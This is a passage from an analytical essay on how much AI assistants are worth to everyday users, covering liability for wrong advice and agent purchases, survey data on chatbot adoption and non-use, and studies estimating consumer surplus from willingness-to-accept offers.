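An American user of ChatGPT would start in a weak position because they agreed to check the answer and not to use it in place of professional advice, and OpenAI did not promise that it would be accurate. The user could claim that OpenAI was negligent, but the court in *Walters* refused to infer negligence just because ChatGPT is known to make mistakes. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the model's autonomy as a defence, but it has better ones. The Product Liability Directive would not help a European user either, because the loss is purely financial.

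| Source of the wrong date | Most promising claim | Most the user could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT, United States | Negligence, despite the terms | $100 |
| ChatGPT Plus, United States | Negligence, despite the terms | $240 |
| ChatGPT, consumer in the EEA | OpenAI did not use reasonable skill and care | $500 |
| A tax firm's own chatbot | Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | $500, unless the contract limits it |

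The American figures assume that the cap is enforceable and that the user has paid for Plus for a full year. Even then, a claim is hardly worth making. With a one in four chance of winning, which seems generous, a Plus subscriber could expect $60 on average and a free user $25, in return for preparing the case and paying any filing fee. A European user faces no cap, but would need to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, which a single wrong date does not prove.

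None of the cases above ended with the maker of a general assistant repaying money that an ordinary user had lost through wrong advice. Some users may have recovered money privately, since arbitration is confidential and companies can settle small complaints quietly. But the terms and the cost of making a claim give most people little reason to try. Step 2 is close to true for small financial losses, but much less true for deaths, serious injuries and damaged reputations, where the possible payments are large enough to attract lawyers.

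### When the assistant buys the wrong thing

An assistant that shops for the user can lose them money more directly. Suppose it has the user's card details and orders a coat in the wrong size or books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong weekend. Either mistake might cost $180.

OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, put this loss on the user. Users of Dots, its agents that act on a user's behalf, are responsible for the agents' actions and transactions. They must give suitable instructions about purchases, monitor their accounts, and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider. Anthropic also makes users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them, and warns that these actions may contain errors or not turn out as the user intended.

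The payment provider may decline to handle the complaint too. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which cover the Link payment service, the buyer is responsible for purchases and the merchant for the quality of the goods, returns and most refunds. Stripe has no general obligation to resolve disputes between them. It has separate terms for purchases by AI agents, and those terms may give the buyer further rights.

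Card issuers usually help customers when a thief uses their card, and US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. But someone who gave an assistant their card and told it to shop has probably authorised the purchase, even if the assistant chose badly. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as described, but this coat arrived as ordered. OpenAI is therefore sending users to their bank with a complaint that may not fit any of the bank's usual grounds for a refund.

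That leaves the merchant, which has done nothing wrong and owes only what its returns policy or the law requires. Consumers in the EU can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user might lose only the return postage on the coat. This right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the user would probably lose the full $180. Blaming the assistant is unlikely to persuade the hotel. If the hotel sued in California, the law might not allow that defence, because AB 316 applies to people who use AI as well as those who develop it.

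Wrong purchases are easier to notice than wrong tax advice because the user gets a receipt and can compare it with what they asked for, perhaps in time to cancel. They can also have the assistant ask for approval before paying. Checking a size or a date in a shopping basket takes only a few seconds, but an assistant that needs approval for every purchase saves less time.

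## How often ordinary life calls for an assistant

An assistant's wrong answers and purchases can only hurt people who use it for those tasks, and step 3 of the argument is that everyday life seldom gives people a reason to do so. Low use can have several causes. Some people have no task an assistant could help with, perhaps because they spend their free time gardening, cooking familiar meals and seeing friends. Others have a suitable task but don't recognise it, like someone who spends an evening trying to understand a letter from their pension provider without knowing that an assistant could explain it from a photo. Still others have a better way of doing the task, such as checking a weather app to see whether it will rain.

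These causes predict different effects from better models, training and new products.

| Why someone rarely uses an assistant | Effect of a better model | Effect of advice or training | Effect of a new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable task | None, unless it can do new kinds of task | None | None, unless it can do new kinds of task |
| Suitable task not recognised | Little | More use | More use if the product points out the task |
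| Another way is better | More use if errors were the problem | Little | More use if it takes less effort than the alternative |

The critics are right about step 3 if most light users have no suitable task, but if most have one they haven't recognised, an assistant could be worth much more to them than their current use suggests.

### Evans's argument about shallow use

Evans has been making a version of step 3 since his 2024 essay *The AI summer*. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (May 2025), he put the share of people who found a use for a chatbot every day at between 5% and 15%. At least twice as many knew how to use one but found it useful only once a week. A month later, in *AI metrics*, he added that a product someone uses once a week isn't changing their life. Together with his February 2026 essay on OpenAI's competitive position, these essays make the following argument.

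1. People know what chatbots are and how to use them.
2. Chatbots are free and run on devices people already own.
3. Most people still don't open one every day.
4. So on an average day they can't think of anything to do with it.
5. So it hasn't changed their lives.

Evans doesn't claim to know why people can't think of anything to use a chatbot for. In 2025 he thought people might need time to break old habits, or there might be a problem with the product. He also raised the possibility that most people will use language models mainly as features inside other products, though he didn't think anyone could know yet. For example, a person who reads the AI summary above their search results may see no need to open a chatbot as well. In 2026 Evans suggested that some people are stuck in front of a blank screen, and that for others a chatbot may be the wrong product however good the model becomes.

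Evans is mostly asking whether OpenAI can keep its users, which depends heavily on whether they have formed a habit. His conclusion is also weaker than the claim that an assistant is worth little, because a product can be well worth having without changing anyone's life.

### What the message counts show

Evans's main evidence in 2026 comes from OpenAI's end-of-year promotion, which showed that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. He correctly calculates that this is fewer than three a day on average, but then describes the same 80% as using ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most", which doesn't follow.

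How often someone opens ChatGPT depends on how many messages they send in total and how many they send per conversation. Someone who sent 900 messages in a year had 300 conversations, or nearly six a week, if each contained three messages. If each contained nine, they had 100, or about two a week. Either way, they belong to the 80%, as does someone who sent 20 messages all year.

The figure also includes people who joined late in the year. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. Someone who started in November and sent ten messages every day would have sent about 600 by the end of the year. The count also covers only ChatGPT, so it excludes messages the same people sent to Gemini or Claude.

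*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of actual conversations, gives a different impression. It used automated software to classify a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's launch to July 2025. By then users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the number of weekly users at 700 million, which makes an average of nearly four messages a day for each of them.

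This average doesn't refute Evans, because a few heavy users can raise it a lot. If eight out of ten people send 10 messages a week and the other two send 90, the average is 26, though most send only 10. The real figures must be skewed in a similar way. An average of 26 a week is about 1,350 a year, which is more than 80% of users sent. Even if everyone in that 80% had sent the full 1,000, the remaining fifth would have had to average about 2,750 each, or seven to eight a day. This calculation is rough, because the average covers people active in a given week, while the 80% figure covers anyone who used ChatGPT during the year. Age is part of the explanation. The Harvard Gazette reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical 50-year-old does.

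Evans is therefore right that use is very uneven, and probably right that most users are light users. But message counts can't show on how many days people find a use for ChatGPT.

### How often people say they use chatbots

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and then how often (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

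| How often | All US adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 4% | 8% |
| Several times a day | 12% | 25% |
| About once a day | 8% | 16% |
| Several times a week | 10% | 20% |
| Less often | 15% | 31% |
| Never | 51% | – |

Only about a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily, so step 3 of Evans's argument is true of adults as a whole, but it is barely true of chatbot users, half of whom use one every day. His 2025 estimate that at most 15% of people are daily users is out of date for the United States. However, people may misjudge their own habits, and Pew's question about frequency didn't separate work from private life. Of employed users, 63% use chatbots for work tasks, so some daily users may never open one at home.

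Use has also spread. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot. On the newer question, 49% said they currently use one, though asking about current use should, if anything, produce a lower figure than asking about ever having used one.

Polls reported by Epoch AI show less movement over a shorter period. The share of US registered voters who used AI tools at least "once or twice a week" was 36.5% in early summer 2025 and 38.9% in November. But in Epoch AI's own poll about particular products, 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one in the past week. Naming products probably reminds people of uses they had forgotten or didn't think of as AI. The gap of nearly 20 points gives some support to Evans's complaint in 2025 that the survey question "do you use AI?" is too vague to mean much.

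### What people use assistants for

Most of this use is mundane. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice and help with health or fitness. According to an extract in National Review, only 4.2% of all messages concerned programming, while about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. Errors in such edits are usually easy to catch.

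Private use has grown faster than work use, with messages unrelated to work rising from 53% of the total to more than 70% in about a year. OpenAI has since updated the study on a site called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 on the free version and the individual paid plans, but not business accounts or the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that earlier trends in the balance between work and private use had continued, while people over 35 sent a growing share of messages. The economist David Deming, who helped write the original study, describes what most people get from chatbots as "ordinary help with ordinary problems", and still put the three main topics at about 75% of messages in August 2026.

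Ordinary problems vary by country. A separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal matters accounted for 55% of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan, 62% in India and 64% in Brazil. Health and wellness came first in all four countries. After that, Nigerians favoured creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis favoured questions about religion and translation between Urdu and English, and Brazilians favoured self-reflection.

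Pew found similar habits among chatbot users, 86% of whom use chatbots to search for information, 51% for fun, 42% for medical advice and 40% for diet and fitness. A fifth use them for emotional support and 8% for companionship. These figures count anyone who ever uses a chatbot for these purposes, so they show that many people have had occasion to use an assistant, but not how often.

Google's AI & Economy ATLAS, published in July 2026, covers about 15 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search. It matches private conversations in the United States to the activities in the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend a full day. Search Engine Journal reports that government paperwork, health, money, legal issues and decisions about what to buy each take up a far larger share of conversations than of people's time. People ask much less about eating, dressing,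 cleaning and watching television, which fill most of their time.

This supports part of step 3. Most hours of an ordinary day don't call for an assistant, and a better chatbot wouldn't change that, because it still couldn't do chores such as cleaning. But the occasions that do call for one tend to involve money, health or the law, where advice can do a lot of good or harm depending on its quality.

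### What users think of chatbots

Pew also found that 61% of users said chatbots help their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. For how informed they are, the figures were 58% and 10%. But 74% said chatbots make no difference to their happiness, and only 36% enjoy using them a great deal or a fair amount. Chatbots seem useful to many users without making most of them happier, which fits Evans's remark that chatbots haven't changed most people's lives.

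Americans are more pessimistic about AI in general. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expect it to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive effect. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expect it to be negative and 23% positive. Most (63%) think AI is advancing too quickly, and 71% think it will make their personal information less secure.

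These opinions do not reliably predict who uses chatbots. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use them, at 66%, but also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society. Someone can worry about what AI will do to their career and still use it for household questions, such as how to remove a wine stain from a carpet.

### Why non-users stay away

The largest survey of non-users comes from the EU's statistical office. In 2025, national statistical institutes interviewed around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools*. They asked whether respondents had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney in the last three months to create text, images, code or video, so someone who only looks up facts with a chatbot might have answered no.

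Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of individuals had used AI tools. Among those who hadn't, 64% said the main reason was that they felt no need to. Another 14% weren't sure how to use the tools, 9% didn't know about them, and 7% had concerns about privacy or security.

The 64% is weaker support for step 3 than it looks, because people could answer "no need" for any of the three causes. Someone without a suitable task would choose it, and so would someone who is happy with a search engine. The person struggling with the pension letter probably would too, because people don't feel a need for help they don't know exists.

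Differences by age suggest that a lack of tasks only partly explains why people don't use chatbots. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Younger people have schoolwork, but older people presumably have at least as many questions about health, pensions and official letters, which are among the most common subjects people ask chatbots about. Older people who do use ChatGPT have found plenty of private uses for it. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that only 16% of messages from users aged 66 and over were about work. Older people who don't use it may have other people to ask, settled habits or less confidence with new technology.

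Pew let its 2,502 non-users rate five possible reasons separately, so one person could have several.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concern about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Fear of others' judgment | 3% | 11% |

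The two surveys differ most on privacy and accuracy. In the EU, the four most common reasons add up to 94%, so very few people can have stayed away mainly because they distrusted what chatbots told them. In the United States, three-quarters of non-users gave such distrust as at least a minor reason. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since a person can doubt that chatbots are accurate and still stay away mainly because they don't want one. Americans may also be more suspicious.

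Better accuracy alone would therefore bring in fewer people than Pew's 45% might suggest. Two-thirds of American non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 20% thought it at least somewhat likely. Training might reach a sizeable minority, since 23% of European non-users said their main reason was that they didn't know how to use the tools or didn't know about them. The proportion was higher in the Italian survey described earlier, where most of that group wanted help.

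### Whether people overlook useful tasks

OpenAI's answer to Evans is that people don't know what they are missing. Simo, the company's head of product, writes in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, someone at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

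This comparison doesn't show that the median user is missing anything. Keen bakers use many times as much flour as the median household, but that doesn't mean the household should bake more. Reasoning tokens also measure how much reasoning the model did, which may have little to do with how much the user gained. OpenAI counted only Plus subscribers so that it could compare people with the same access, but this left out the free users whose light use Evans was writing about. OpenAI thinks the result understates the gap.

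OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the company would benefit most from more use. Evans thinks talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks product-market fit, meaning OpenAI hasn't yet found a product that most people want.

Computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives more direct evidence of overlooked tasks, though it consists of only a few anecdotes from March 2025. A student couldn't find information about an obscure software library and hadn't realised that GPT might help. A researcher analysing Aramaic texts didn't know that larger language models could handle Aramaic. Reiter also met people who overestimated AI, including one who had concluded from news reports that it could replace doctors. He recommends looking at what others use the models for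 and trying small experiments, except where safety is at stake.

Both overlooked tasks came from academic work, so they don't show how many ordinary households have similar ones. For a convincing test, researchers could teach a random group of light users what an assistant can do, then check several months later whether they used it more than an untaught group. If they did, it would mean that many people who now see no need for a chatbot already had suitable tasks.

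Some people may just need time to find uses for an assistant. According to OpenAI's Signals data, people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have it. Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the growth in private use came from existing users rather than from newcomers with different interests. Of the replies to Evans, this one has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from people who kept using the product. If average use is calculated only for people who are still active, it will also rise when light users leave.

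The growth in ChatGPT use may not continue. Daily activity among long-term users levelled off from June 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*, which quotes Ars Technica. But the study's data end in July, and many students stop studying in summer, so this is weak evidence of a lasting plateau.

### Assistants that act without being asked

If people can't think of anything to ask, a company can try to build an assistant that doesn't wait for a question. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo writes that OpenAI's earlier feature Pulse was meant to help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* reports that Altman expects the next phase after chatbots and agents to be assistants that run constantly in the background.

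Dots are OpenAI's main attempt so far. *Introducing dots*, which OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, described them as always-on agents. At first only Pro subscribers could use them. Altman said this was because dots need a lot of computing power and OpenAI wanted to learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). After making its models more efficient, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December at no extra cost.

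OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples from home life. A Dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Few people would think of asking a chatbot to watch the price of something they already own, so if Dots do this well, users will no longer need to recognise suitable tasks themselves. Dots might also make an assistant useful on days when its owner never opens it, which would make the number of messages an even poorer measure of its value.

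OpenAI's examples describe what it expects Dots to do. Plus users have had them for only three days, so nobody can yet say how often Dots find such savings. Most people who struggle to think of a use for ChatGPT are on the free version, which doesn't include Dots, and they may be unwilling to pay $20 a month to find out whether one would help. Privacy is another obstacle, because a Dot needs access to the user's email or accounts to notice a higher bill, and more than half of American non-users cite concern about personal information as a major reason for not being users.

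### A tool needed twice a year

Even people who seldom need an assistant may get good value from it. What an assistant is worth over a year is roughly

number of uses × average gain per use over the outside option.

In the earlier recipe example, the assistant was worth 20 cents more than a cooking website, so someone who asks for a recipe every day gains $73 a year. Someone who uses an assistant only twice a year gains as much if each use is worth $36.50. Two tax questions like the one in the same section would be worth only $18.60, since trusting the assistant at 99% accuracy was worth $9.30 more than looking up the rule. A $300 refund on a television would exceed the $292 gained from four years of daily recipes.

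*LifeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle everyday tasks, also does not judge value by time alone. It starts with time-use surveys and adds a survey of willingness to pay, in which 3,837 people each judged 30 kinds of activity. Someone may spend only two hours a year filling in a benefits form and still want help with that more than with any other task.

Some needs arise even less often. OpenAI's report on the capability gap describes Mark Jeffrey, an IT professional in Belgium who learned in 2024 that he had cancer. He used ChatGPT to interpret lab results, translate medical reports between English, French and Dutch, and understand which treatments his insurance would reimburse. He says his quality of life would be a lot lower without it. OpenAI chose a case that went well, but someone in his position could have had little use for an assistant for years before his diagnosis.

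Simo says ChatGPT should be the app that delivers the most value, not necessarily the one people spend the most time on. By that standard, Evans's figures on daily use don't prove that an assistant is worth little. But many people use one so infrequently that each use would have to be valuable for the total to amount to much. A monthly subscription also suits these users badly, since they would pay for many months when they didn't need it.

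Someone who opens an assistant twice a year may not think of it when it would be useful, and has little chance to learn which questions it gets wrong. If those two occasions concern a medical bill and a dispute with a landlord, mistakes are also expensive and hard to spot. A daily user can learn where the assistant goes wrong from minor mistakes, such as a bad recipe that wastes a dollar's worth of vegetables.

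## How much access is worth to the people who have it

People don't keep a record of how much they gain from each use of an assistant, so economists can instead ask how much money it would take to make them stop. When researchers asked American users, the typical user wanted about $11 to go a month without any AI tools, but about one in eight turned down $500.

### Buying something and being paid to give it up

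While willingness to pay is the most a person would give for something they don't have, willingness to accept is the least they would take to give up something they do have. If U is how well off a person is, and y is the money they have, then for access to an assistant

U(y − willingness to pay, with access) = U(y, without access)

U(y + willingness to accept, without access) = U(y, with access).

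In both cases the sum leaves the person exactly as well off as they were before the exchange.

Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, summed over all buyers. A free version has a price of zero, so its surplus is the full amount users would have been willing to pay. Researchers can also estimate surplus from willingness to accept, the smallest payment people would take to give up a product. As Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, a page from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, people who give up a product also stop paying for it. Someone who gets $50 of value from a $20 plan would therefore need only $30 to give it up, which is their surplus.

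The most people would pay for a product (willingness to pay) can differ widely from the least they would take to give it up (willingness to accept). A student with $15 left this month can't pay more than $15 for help with a visa application, but could refuse $200 to go without it. People also tend to mind losing something they have more than they would enjoy gaining it. Both effects make willingness to accept the larger figure, and the gap grows when there is no equally good substitute. Willingness to accept is therefore a poor guide to what a company could charge.

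The sum a person would accept also depends on what they give up. Someone might want $60 to go without all AI assistants for a month, but only $2 to go without ChatGPT alone, because Gemini would do nearly as well. Neither sum measures what they would pay for a subscription, which depends only on what the subscription adds to the free version.

### What American users said they would want

The main evidence comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which asked US adults whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no. Only people who had used such a tool could take part.

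A yes or no to a single offer reveals little about one person, but the answers of many people show how acceptance rises with the offer. The researchers fitted a logit model to them, which is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted share between 0% and 100%:

share who accept $p = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^β).

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and the slope β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer, from $0 to the highest offer of $500.

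| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the survey | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last row is the product of the mean, the number of users and twelve months. For 2026,

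$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion.

The number of users comes from a separate study of adoption and excludes everyone over 64, which lowers the total.

The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its table but as $2.27 in parts of the text, which describe the rise to $11.40 as roughly fivefold. From $3.39, the rise is a little more than threefold. The paper also reports a median of only $0.52 from a small sample of 502 people in December 2024.

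Nguyen's page adds a July 2026 survey that puts the surplus at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. But the growth since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

### Why the mean is eleven times the median

Suppose five users would want $0, $2, $11, $60 and $550 to give up access. The median is $11, but the mean is about $125 because the user who wants $550 accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total. The survey's 2026 results have almost exactly this median and mean.

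The published mean and median determine the rest of the curve. With the median fixed at $11.48, only a slope of about 0.41 makes the area under the refusal curve up to $500 equal the mean of $124.50. At an offer of $20, (20/11.48)^0.41 is about 1.26, so the share who would refuse is 1/2.26, or 44%. The same calculation gives the following shares for the other offers. They are estimates from the two published figures and do not appear in the paper.

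| Offer for one month without AI tools | Estimated share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 17–18% |

In the paper's regressions, doubling the offer leads about six more users in every hundred to accept it. The slope of the estimated curve implies almost the same increase.

When the payment offered for giving up access rises from $10 to $500, only a third of users change their answer. Many would apparently accept about $10, and many others would refuse a much larger sum.

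Because the curve is flat, the mean depends heavily on where the researchers stop counting. The area under the estimated curve is about $38.50 up to $100 and would be about $200 up to $1,000. With no limit it would be infinite, because each time the offer doubles, refusals fall by only about a quarter while the range of dollars counted doubles. No one places an infinite value on a chatbot, so the curve must fall faster somewhere beyond $500, but the survey can't show where.

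A sign of this already appears at $500, where the estimated curve puts refusals at 17% to 18% of users but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report only 12%. If refusals fell in a straight line from 24% at $200 to 12% at $500, the mean would be about $118. However, the 12% who refused $500 want more than that, and the calculation counts them as if they wanted exactly $500, so the paper treats its total as a possible underestimate. They contribute at least $60 to the mean, about half of it.

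Their reasons for refusing therefore matter. Some may depend on an assistant for their income or for help with a disability. Others may have objected to being paid to give up access, or not believed the offer. Each 1% of users who would refuse any sum adds $5 to the mean, so if 5% refused out of principle or disbelief, they would account for $25 of the $124.50. The researchers screened out bots and inattentive respondents, but an attentive person can still refuse on principle. Such refusals affect the median much less.

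### How fast valuations have grown

The increase from $98 to $124.50 may be smaller than it looks. Collis's slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, give the raw survey answers behind a mean of $98. Of the users surveyed, 55.9% refused $1, 42.1% refused $20 and 12.2% refused $400, the highest offer. Joining all seven results with straight lines gives a mean of $98.06. The median, read from the same results on a logarithmic scale, is $3.40.

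Although the paper lists offers up to $500 for both years, these figures match its 2025 column so closely that they probably come from the same data. If so, the earlier mean was calculated only up to $400 and the later one up to $500. Cutting off the estimated 2026 curve at $400 as well lowers its mean to about $106, only 8% more than $98.

The dates are also in doubt. The slides date the survey to the end of 2024. Brynjolfsson and Collis also used the same $98 in their public estimate of a $97 billion surplus for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). If that date is right, the growth took about 15 months instead of eight.

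The median rose from $3.39 to $11.48, but when the curve is flat, a small change in opinion moves the median a lot. In the slides, about 44% of users would already have refused $11.48 to give up access, so only another 6% had to refuse it for the median to reach that amount. The share refusing $20 was 42% then and about 44% in 2026, so the number of people strongly attached to these tools may have changed little.

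### Whose valuations these are

The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. They matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who earn money online may have more use for an assistant than most. A quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription, counting those whose employers paid for it. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card records that 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major AI service. The sample looks more typical in how often people used the tools. Of the respondents, 44% called themselves regular users, and about half of the chatbot users in Pew's February poll used one every day.

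People's valuations varied most with how often they used AI. Holding other characteristics constant, the median was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent users, $9.40 higher for men than for women, and $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work than for those who didn't. Paying for a subscription added only $2.90. The link with frequency is reassuring because random answers would not produce it, but it also means that a sample with too many frequent users would inflate the estimates.

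Other things being equal, older users valued access more than younger ones, by about $6 for each standard deviation of age. Older people are much less likely to use an assistant, so those who do may have the best reasons to. Using an assistant for technical tasks, finding information or practical guidance was associated with higher valuations, but using one for writing was not, perhaps because people find writing help easier to do without.

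Nearly half of respondents used AI for their jobs, and the question didn't separate work from home. Part of the $124.50 therefore reflects AI's value at work rather than for personal tasks such as planning dinner or writing to a landlord. On the other hand, the figure may be too low if respondents didn't think of the AI built into search engines and customer service, which they would find hard to avoid for a month.

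The question also covered all the tools together, so the answers can't be split into a value for each company's tool. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, and users of any particular assistant did not value it significantly more than other users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest the first result may mean that the tools are close substitutes. If they are, most users would lose very little if any one tool became unavailable.

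A month is also too short a period to measure what an assistant is worth to someone who needs it twice a year. If each of those occasions is worth $36.50 to them, they lose nothing by giving it up in most months and would reasonably accept a dollar or two to do so. The mean reflects these occasional needs, because in any month some people will be facing a tax return or a diagnosis. Since the median doesn't reflect them, it may understate what a typical user gains over a whole year.

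These figures cover only users. About 44% of Americans aged 18 to 64 don't use generative AI, even though they could for free. If access is worth nothing to them, only about 41% of all adults in that age group would want more than $1 to give it up for a month, about 25% would want more than $20, and the median adult would accept less than $1.

### What people do when the money is real

Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up. Answers to hypothetical offers can be too high, since people may exaggerate how attached they are to something, or too low, since they may fail to imagine how much they would miss it.

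Researchers can discourage both by carrying out some of the offers. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents saw a list of payments, starting at $5, and said whether they would deactivate Instagram for a month for each one. The researchers then picked one respondent in 150 and one payment from the list, and that person could get the money if they had accepted that payment and left Instagram. Under these rules, a respondent who asks for more than they really want risks missing a payment they would have been glad to take.

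Such a method gave a median of $37.76 a month for Facebook in surveys from 2016 and 2017, according to slides by Brynjolfsson (2025). Collis says that real offers for Facebook gave values 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. If the same were true of AI tools, the 2026 median would be about $40 instead of $11.48. But the ratio may not apply to AI tools, because a search engine can replace much of what an assistant does. People who give up Facebook lose touch with particular people, and they may underestimate that loss until they face it. Brynjolfsson's slides also give a median of $150 a year for Wikipedia, or $12.50 a month, which is close to the $11.48 for AI tools.

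No study seems to have used real offers in this way to find the least that people would accept to give up assistants. Several have instead asked what people would pay for them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's Llama model and then bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. The bidding followed the rules of the honest-bidding auctions described earlier, but the bids were hypothetical. The mean bid was $2.96 a week and the median $2.50, and 18.2% of bids were zero. People bid $0.43 more for a version trained on their own earlier ratings than for the standard one.

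A bid of $2.50 a week comes to about $11 a month. That is surprisingly high for a small model in September 2025, when people could use stronger assistants for free, and suggests that people bid generously because they didn't expect to pay. The $10 limit also hid any higher valuations, which helps explain why the mean was so close to the median.

Studies that did involve real money measured narrower things. Participants bid for a preferred model in Karim's experiment and for a diagram tool in the one by Anthis and colleagues, not for access to any assistant. Li, Liang and Peng (2024) studied something closer to everyday use. Their 379 American participants were willing to give up some payment for ChatGPT's help with a piece of writing, especially if it wrote the text itself and the task was creative.

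### A trial that paid people to stop

One trial has paid people to go without assistants, although it was meant to study loneliness. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to two weeks without assistants and the other 319 to one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone.

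Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 (about 37%) said they would accept $40 a week. The estimated curve suggests that 75% of users would accept that amount, which is about $173 a month. Real users may therefore want more money to give up access than the survey implies. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the 7,900 may have dropped out for other reasons before answering, and others may not have wanted to take part in a study.

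Of the 306 people assigned to go two weeks without AI assistants, 214 did so and completed the final survey. For these people, all fairly heavy users, two weeks of access was evidently worth no more than the $80 bonus. Another 49 reached the end but had used an assistant, even though the bonus depended on not using one. The trial can't show the least the 214 would have accepted, or how much the people who turned down $40 a week would have wanted.

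The study gives some idea of what people lose by stopping. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in mood, general well-being or hours of work. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT.

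An alternative such as asking a friend can be worth more than the answer it produces. If people don't notice this when they name a price for giving up an assistant, they will ask for more than they would lose. The evidence for that is still thin. Participants reported the effect themselves and knew which group they were in. More of the one-day group also dropped out (26%, compared with 14%). Equal working hours don't prove that the assistant was no help at work, because people may have got less done in the same time.

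Two weeks after the trial, people from the two-week group reported less AI use than the others, but the usage records that about half of the participants shared showed no significant difference. If most people had found they were better off without an assistant, the drop would probably have been clearer.

### Two readings of "little value"

The economist Paul Krugman made a strong version of the critics' claim in September 2026, writing in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* that hardly any of the benefits of AI were reaching regular Americans. His evidence was mainly about jobs and construction. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) objected that Krugman had basically ignored the benefits to consumers.

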